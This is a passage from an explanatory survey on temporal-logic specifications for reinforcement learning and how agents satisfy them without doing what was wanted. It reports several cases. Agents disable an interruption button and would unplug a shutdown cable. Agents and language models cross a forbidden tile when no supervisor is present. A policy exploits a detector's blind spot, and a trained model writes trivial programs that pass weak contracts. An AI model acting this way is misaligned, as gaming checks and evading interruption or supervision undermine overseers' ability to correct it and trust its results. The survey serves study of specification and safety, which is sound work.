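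In a test of PICK, 50 crowdworkers used it without ever seeing a formula, and they were not expected to know LTL. For three sentences about a light panel, they ended up with the correct formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL had written correct formulas for the same sentences 43% and 44% of the time. PICK did clearly better on only one of the three sentences, about a light that is on at exactly one step.

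The comparison gives PICK an advantage, because its users only had to choose among candidates that always included a correct formula. The candidates came from participants in the earlier studies, so the experiment doesn't show how well PICK works with formulas from a language model. Judging runs also takes some effort, and Prasad and colleagues expect too many candidates to bore or overwhelm users.

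### Learning a formula from examples

A program can also search for a formula that fits runs a person has accepted or rejected, but many formulas may fit. Suppose the designer accepts the courier's run 1, which visits the coffee machine and then the mail room, and rejects run 2, which visits them in the opposite order. F(coffee and F mail) fits both verdicts, but so does (not mail) U coffee, which requires the courier to reach the coffee machine without visiting the mail room first. A courier that goes to the coffee machine and stays there forever satisfies the second formula but never fetches the mail.

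*Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) studies when labelled examples can single out one formula. If formulas can be of any size, no finite set of examples can do this for "F coffee", because "coffee within N steps" fits the same examples when N is large enough.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, therefore limit the size of the formulas and let the program choose the examples. Their learner, which uses LTLf, works as follows:

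1. List every formula up to the chosen size that fits the verdicts so far.
2. Pick one as the current hypothesis and another as its rival.
3. Find a run on which they disagree, and ask the user whether that run is acceptable. If there is no such run, the two formulas are equivalent, so drop the rival.
4. Remove every formula that conflicts with the answer, and repeat until no rival is left.

In their main example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. Two of the candidates were

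A: G(pickup implies F X deliver)

B: G(pickup implies X((not pickup) U deliver)).

| Run | User's verdict | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickup, then deliver | accept | true | true |
| pickup and deliver in a single step | reject | false | false |
| pickup, pickup, deliver | reject | true | false |

Both formulas fit the first two verdicts. They differ on the last run, because A allows a second pickup before the delivery. The user can also give a hint in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup", and the learner starts its search with formulas that fit the hint. The learner needed 16 verdicts to find B with this hint and 20 without it.

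Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found all 36 and needed fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial runs. It sometimes started with millions of candidates.

However, the "user" in these experiments was a program that knew the target formula. A person may misjudge a run, and one wrong verdict is enough to permanently remove the correct formula. Prasad and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried PICK on regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. When a single disagreement eliminated a candidate, many participants eliminated every candidate, so PICK now requires two disagreements. Roy and Huang's guarantee also requires the correct formula to be within the size limit.

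### Connecting the formula to the system

A correct formula is useful only if its propositions refer to the right things. Danso and colleagues found that models sometimes treated a whole sentence, such as "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute", as one proposition. An extreme example for the courier would be "F errand_done_safely". This formula is short and hard to get wrong, but only because it leaves the entire specification to whoever writes the labelling function.

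Choosing among propositions that a system already has is also difficult. *GinSign* (2025) tested the translator Lang2LTL on traffic lights, search and rescue, and a warehouse. All of its formulas had the right logical structure, but the share that also used the right propositions was 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue, and 38.8% for the warehouse.

### A detector with a blind spot

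Even if the formula and propositions are right, a detector still has to determine when each proposition is true. Suppose the courier's hazard zone is a strip 100 squares long and one square deep. In a test that crosses every square equally often, the detector misses 1% of the crossings. It may have a 1% chance of missing any given crossing, or it may catch every crossing on 99 squares and none on the last, which a pillar hides from the camera.

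The table shows how often each route satisfies the courier's formula, first in reality and then according to each kind of detector. We assume that the robot always completes the errand.

| Route | Steps | True satisfaction | Recorded, random misses | Recorded, hidden square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across an ordinary square | 10 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Across the square behind the pillar | 12 | 0% | 1% | 100% |
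| Around the strip | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With random misses, the learner still goes around the strip, because almost every crossing counts as a failure. With the hidden square, two routes have a perfect recorded score. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for finishing the errand and the discount factor is 0.99, the route behind the pillar has a discounted return of 0.89 and the detour 0.55. The learner therefore chooses the route behind the pillar, and the robot enters the hazard zone on every run with no recorded violations.

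A detector's average accuracy can thus be a poor guide to its accuracy on the trained policy. The test crossings were spread over the whole strip, but the policy always crosses at the one place where the detector fails. More test runs with the same detector don't reveal the problem. After 299 recorded successes, an engineer would conclude with 95% confidence that the policy succeeds at least 99% of the time, even though it never succeeds. A shield that relied on the same detector would also let the robot through.

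False alarms are also a problem, because a single one puts the automaton permanently in the memory state "failed". If the detector gives a false alarm with probability 0.001 per step, a robot that stays far from the zone still has a 39% chance of reaching that state within 500 steps.

### Treating labels as evidence

Parac and colleagues developed a method for noisy labels, called Prob-IRM, in which the agent calculates how likely each event is, given what its sensors report. Suppose the robot is in the hazard zone on 1% of its steps. The sensor detects the zone 99% of the time and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other steps. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

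(0.01 × 0.99)/(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.5.

An ordinary reward machine would move to "failed" after this alarm, even though the robot is as likely to be safe as not. Prob-IRM instead keeps a probability for each machine state and uses these probabilities to give the agent extra rewards for progress.

It also learns the reward machine. A search program looks for a small machine that fits the recorded runs, giving priority to runs with the least uncertain labels. When a new run probably doesn't fit the current machine, the program searches again. In tests at several noise levels, agents trained this way did about as well as agents with handwritten reward machines, and better than a recurrent network that had to learn what to remember.

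The calculation needs reasonable estimates of how often the sensor is wrong, and an average error rate won't reveal a blind spot. With the numbers above, the calculated chance of being in the hazard zone when the sensor is silent is about one in 10,000. Behind the pillar, the robot is always in the zone but the sensor is always silent, so the agent would be almost certain that it was safe.

The method also relies on a correct signal that the agent has reached the goal or failed permanently. In Parac and colleagues' set-up, the environment provides this signal. For a real courier, someone would have to build a detector for these outcomes too.

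### Doing without a labelling function

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove the separate labelling function. In their machines, each transition has a condition on the numbers the agent observes. Instead of waiting for the label "coffee", the courier's machine could move to "has coffee" when

2.5 ≤ x ≤ 3.5 and 5.5 ≤ y ≤ 6.5,

where x and y are the robot's coordinates. If the designer supplies the machine, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under its usual conditions. As with ordinary reward machines, the learner can use each real step to update its estimates for every machine state.

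Their other algorithm learns the machine during training. It starts with a one-state machine and compares the rewards this machine predicts with those the environment gives. When they differ, it saves the run and searches for a machine that correctly predicts the rewards in all the saved runs. The designer provides either a list of possible conditions or templates such as "x is between _ and _", where the algorithm fills in the numbers. In the experiments, both algorithms did better than standard reinforcement learning and matched existing reward-machine methods.

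The conditions still serve as a labelling function, although they are easier to inspect than a neural network. They suit observations such as positions and speeds, but nobody could write a short list of inequalities on pixel values that identifies a spill in a camera image. The learning algorithm also needs an environment that already gives the right rewards, so someone must have programmed the task correctly. A condition on coordinates describes only one layout, so if somebody moves the coffee machine, the robot will keep going to its old location.

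## Does satisfying the formula show that the agent did what was wanted?

A policy can satisfy a specification in a way its author did not intend, even when the formula and labels are correct. For example, a rule of the form "after X, do Y" is true of every run in which X never happens. Verification researchers call this vacuous satisfaction, and *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) measured how often it occurs in trained agents.

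### Rules that never come into play

The main example uses FrozenLake, a standard grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. One square carries the label "act" and another the label "reset". The formula, which applies to runs that end, is

F goal and G not hole and G(act implies F reset).

Two paths reach the goal safely in eight moves. One crosses the act square and later the reset square, as the last clause requires. The other never enters the act square, so it satisfies the last clause without a reset. Both paths satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward, so an evaluation that reports only satisfaction and reward gives both the same results.

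Bacchiani separates them by checking whether a successful run would still satisfy the formula if a reset were impossible. Replacing "reset" with "false" turns the last clause into G not act. The path that avoids the act square passes this stricter test, and the other fails. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs that pass, so it is 0 if every success depended on the reset and 1 if none did.

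A policy's *excess* is its vacuity score minus the average vacuity score of other trained policies that satisfy the formula about equally often and earn about the same task reward. Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards: the ordinary task reward, a sparse reward for each run that satisfies the formula, and the sparse reward plus shaping rewards for progress.

| Reward | Average excess | 95% interval | Successful policies that never needed the reset |
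|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

(The last two counts follow from the averages, because each policy takes a single path on this map and therefore scores 0 or 1.)

Both paths, vacuous or not, earn the full sparse reward, and the shaping rewards, like those for reward machines, leave the best policies unchanged. The type of reward instead affects which of the two equally good paths the learner tends to settle on. The effect also appeared with a second learning algorithm and other settings, but FrozenLake was the only environment where it occurred. In a taxi task, every agent, whatever its reward, avoided the situation that triggers a maintenance rule.

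Vacuous satisfaction can also be what the designer wants. If the courier robot must call a cleaner whenever it spills coffee, the best policy never spills any. The test runs then contain no evidence about what the robot does after a spill. Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force the trigger, which would provide that evidence. The paper also recommends preferring or retraining towards a policy that exercises the clause, but that would be a mistake here because it would favour a robot that spills.

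Deleting a clause and retraining can mislead as a test of whether the clause matters. A policy that satisfies the full formula with probability 1 also satisfies the formula without the clause with probability 1, so it is optimal for both. If the two training runs produce different policies, the learner may just have chosen differently among equally optimal policies.

### Two gridworlds with a hidden score

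Bacchiani applied the same audit to tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In some of these small environments, the agent's reward leaves out part of what the designers want, and a hidden score measures the rest.

In the Safe Interruptibility task, the route to the goal crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode, much as warehouse staff might switch off a robot. A button disables this mechanism. The designers want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so it should leave the button alone. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the route takes 12 steps with the button and 8 without. Reaching the goal adds 50 points and each step subtracts 1, so an agent that presses the button always scores 38. An agent that leaves it alone scores 42 if it gets through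 and −100 if it is stopped until step 100, an average of −29.

As these numbers suggest, agents trained on the task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs. Bacchiani trained others on the formula

F goal and G not button.

None of these agents pressed it, with either the sparse or the shaped reward. They satisfied the formula half the time, which is the highest possible rate because the tile stops the agent in the other half.

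The formula includes the button, so whoever wrote it already knew the button was a danger. They could have fixed the original reward instead, since any penalty above 67 for pressing the button makes it the worse choice. The formula also doesn't make the agent indifferent to interruption, because an interrupted run never reaches the goal and counts as a failure. If the robot could also disable the interruption mechanism by unplugging a cable, a well-trained agent would do so, because it would raise the probability of satisfying the formula from 0.5 to 1.

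The Absent Supervisor task has a shortcut across a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and only then does the agent lose 30 points for crossing. The shortcut therefore pays 47 without the supervisor and 17 with the supervisor there, while the long way round always pays 41. The designers want the agent to take the long way every time. The audit formula was

F goal and G(supervisor absent implies not forbidden tile).

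All 50 agents trained on the task reward satisfied this formula only half of the time, as expected from the payoffs. The 50 agents trained on the sparse reward did no better. That reward has the same best policies as the shaped reward, so the agents failed to learn the behavior it rewarded. All 50 agents trained on the shaped reward satisfied the formula every time.

An agent could cross the forbidden tile in front of the supervisor, behave well otherwise, and still score 100%. The formula restricts the agent only when the supervisor is away, and the formula-based rewards do not include the 30-point penalty. The simpler clause "G not forbidden tile" would rule out such crossings.

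In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of these tasks to four language models without explaining the goals. All four preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. On the interruption task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an almost perfect hidden score, but its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked straight onto the tile and, when the tile stopped it, concluded that it had picked up the object.

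### Controllers and models that exploited a specification

Some of the clearest documented cases come from reactive synthesis, in which a program computes a controller directly from a temporal-logic formula, without learning. The formula usually has the form "assumptions imply guarantees", so the controller must do its job as long as the environment behaves as assumed. A controller can satisfy this formula without doing its job if it forces an assumption to be false.

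A controller can satisfy its specification without doing what was wanted if it makes one of the specification's assumptions false. Maoz and Ringert (2016) describe a case in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, for which they built a real Lego forklift to carry cargo between stations. An early version of their specification assumed that driving forward would eventually take the forklift off a station, and that the station sensor's reading would not change while the forklift stood still. The resulting controller drove forward on a station and, if the forklift was still there one step later, stopped it for good. The sensor then kept detecting the station, which made the first assumption false, so the specification no longer required the forklift to deliver anything.

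Maoz and Ringert found the cause because their tool recorded a reason for every transition and this controller had only 80 states. Their final controllers had about 3,000 states, too many to inspect by hand.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that satisfy a formula by making its assumptions fail. In the paper's example, two robots share a maze of six cells. The first must keep visiting two of the corners, and it may assume that the second will keep visiting the other two. The tool's solution parks the first robot in one of the second robot's corners forever. This makes the assumption fail, so the first robot satisfies its formula even though it doesn't keep visiting its own corners. A reinforcement learner trained on the same formula would get the full reward for doing the same.

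They fix this by requiring that the second robot always be able to reach its corners. LTL cannot express this, or the instruction that a robot should always be able to return to the start, so they build the requirement into the synthesis algorithm. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) instead helps the designer find the situations in which a controller could force an assumption to fail, so the designer can repair the specification before using it.

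Reinforcement learning produced a similar result in software verification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each task came with a formal contract stating what the program must do, and the model earned the full reward when the verifier proved that its program met it. The average reward on test tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum.

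Tan then read some of the programs. One contract required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's program returned 0 without solving the problem. Another contract contained a function that computed the answer, and the model's program just called that function. Both programs met their contracts, so the verifier correctly accepted them.

After a filter removed tasks with weak or leaky contracts, the average reward peaked at 24.7% and later fell to 9.7%. The new tasks were also harder and came from more sources, so the drop does not show how much of the earlier reward came from bad contracts. Tan inspected only five tasks in detail, enough to establish that the model exploited its specifications but not how often it did so.

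The danger is greater when the model writes the specification itself. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a model to write contracts for existing programs, and gives no reward for an empty one such as "ensures true". Without this rule, an empty contract that passes the verifier could get more reward than a meaningful one that fails, and the model might learn to write empty contracts.

### What logic makes easier

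None of this shows that a reward would have been easier to get right. Littman and colleagues compare a specification to a program that takes an environment as input and outputs a policy. A good specification should therefore work in many environments, and a formula comes closer to this than a reward does. A reward also has to score every good and bad outcome on one scale, and it is hard to decide how many points to deduct for a scuffed wall compared with a dropped fork. A formula can forbid both without scoring either. Many standard learning tasks can be specified in a few symbols, such as G not fallen for balancing a pole, or F G upright for swinging up a pendulum and keeping it upright.

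The forklift project supports the claim that formulas are easy to extend and reuse. Maoz and Ringert first built a controller that acted once every two seconds, then one that ran continuously. For the second version, they kept all 7 assumptions and all 12 guarantees, added two of each, and redefined one helper variable. They also used a catalogue of patterns, such as "P occurs between Q and R", which made them more confident that the formulas expressed what they intended.

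Formal specifications can also reveal conflicting requirements before the agent runs. When a new requirement made the forklift's task impossible, the synthesis program reported this within seconds. If a designer writes conflicting requirements into a reward, training goes ahead anyway, and the agent learns a compromise that nobody chose.

After training, the same formulas can be used to check the agent's behaviour. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), researchers have translated German motorway rules on following distance and overtaking into temporal logic, so that a program can check whether a drive obeys them.

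Reuse has limits, though, because specifications often include assumptions about the environment. The forklift's designers first assumed that turning would always clear its distance sensor's view. They inspected the controller and found no fault, but the real forklift drove into a corner of the room, turned to face another wall and stopped.

### A harm that nobody listed

The most serious objection to formal specifications is that a formula covers only what its author thought of. Suppose the courier robot can complete its errand by three routes that all avoid the hazard zone. It gets a reward of 1 when it finishes, with a discount factor of 0.99.

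| Route | Steps | Side effect | Original formula | With "G not exit blocked" added | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the fire exit | 20 | Pushes a trolley in front of the exit | true | false | 0.82 |
| Through the server room | 24 | Pulls out a network cable | true | true | 0.79 |
| Along the main corridor | 30 | None | true | true | 0.74 |

The robot takes the first route and blocks the fire exit on its first trip, yet it satisfies the formula with probability 1. As with the square behind the pillar, neither a shield nor more test runs would reveal the problem, because no label records where the trolley is.

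Once somebody notices the trolley, the designer can add the clause "G not exit blocked" and a detector for it. A robot trained on the new formula then takes the second route and pulls out the cable. It takes the harmless corridor only after the designer has discovered and listed both side effects, because that route is the longest and nothing in the formula makes up for the extra steps.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made the same point about rewards. A designer who worries that a robot will knock over a vase can add a penalty for it, but "perform task X" usually comes with many common-sense conditions that nobody writes down. Leike and colleagues call trying to list them all "labor-intensive and brittle". *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) adds that more capable systems will be better at finding the gaps, so a list that works for today's courier may fail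 for a more capable one.

Supporters of logic can fairly reply that every way of stating a goal has this weakness. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes it for rewards and for the goals of planning programs. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) finds it in plain-language instructions too, since users rarely mention what an agent should leave alone. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, including agents that did their task as stated without achieving its purpose.

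A formula at least makes it easy to add a missing requirement. Adding the clause about the fire exit doesn't change the hazard clause, whereas a designer has to weigh a new penalty against all the existing rewards. A formula is also a short list of requirements that colleagues can check for omissions before training, although people tend to approve specifications too readily. This helps most when somebody can foresee the harm, as with the interruption button, and much less when the harm is harder to foresee, as with the network cable.

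To cover effects that nobody listed, researchers have tried a general penalty for any difference between the actual world and the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent penalised this way may finish its task and then undo the result. The courier might fetch the coffee and the mail and then take both back. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an agent penalised for any change at all will also resist changes made by others, so the courier might stop a colleague from moving the trolley.

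People may also disagree about what counts as harm. The cleaner may have wanted the trolley out of the corridor. *Be Considerate* notes that a side effect bad for one party can be good for another.

### Degrees of success and priorities

An ordinary formula cannot rank the runs that satisfy it, as the hot-coffee example showed, and it cannot rank the runs that violate it either. Under the formula, a robot that enters the hazard zone for one step fails as badly as one that stays there all day. If a flood makes the hazard zone unavoidable, every run violates the formula, so the formula gives the robot no reason to limit its time there.

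One answer is to use formulas that produce a score instead of a true-or-false result. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) turns LTLf formulas into programs that reward an agent throughout a run according to how far it has met the formula. In the paper's experiments, agents with these graded rewards did at least as well as agents with true-or-false rewards, and in some environments they completed more of the task and learned faster. The scores still depend on the labels and requirements the designer supplied, so a higher score for the courier would give no information about the trolley.

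Another answer is to rank the requirements. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) did this for self-driving cars with a rulebook, which puts rules in order of priority. Each rule measures how badly a run breaks it, for example by the time spent above a speed limit or the energy of a collision with a person. One run is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a more important one. A car may therefore cross a double line to avoid hitting an obstacle. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, combines rulebooks with signal temporal logic, whose robustness scores can measure the size of each violation.

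In the flood, a courier with a rulebook would choose the route with the least time in the hazard zone. But if the rulebook strictly ranks "time in the hazard zone" above "time to finish", the courier will accept a delay of a whole day to avoid one extra second in the zone. Censi and colleagues allow the designer to avoid this by giving the two rules equal rank and combining them with weights. The designer then has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth a second of danger, as they would when writing a reward function. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) concludes that such trade-offs need feedback from users, because they depend on how much harm people will tolerate.

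Adding a rule to a rulebook later can also change earlier decisions. Censi and colleagues call this "potentially destructive" and show that the existing order of runs is sure to be preserved only if the new rule has the lowest priority. For the courier, a rule against blocking exits would be useless at that level, because "time to finish" would outrank it and the robot would still push the trolley in front of the fire exit to save ten steps. The rule has to rank higher, and the designer must then check which other choices it has reversed.

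Some priorities are moral or legal decisions. In one driving example, a car can no longer stop and must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the next lane. The planned path changed when the rulebook gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions caused by others. Censi and colleagues think that national regulations should ideally set such priorities, after public discussion.
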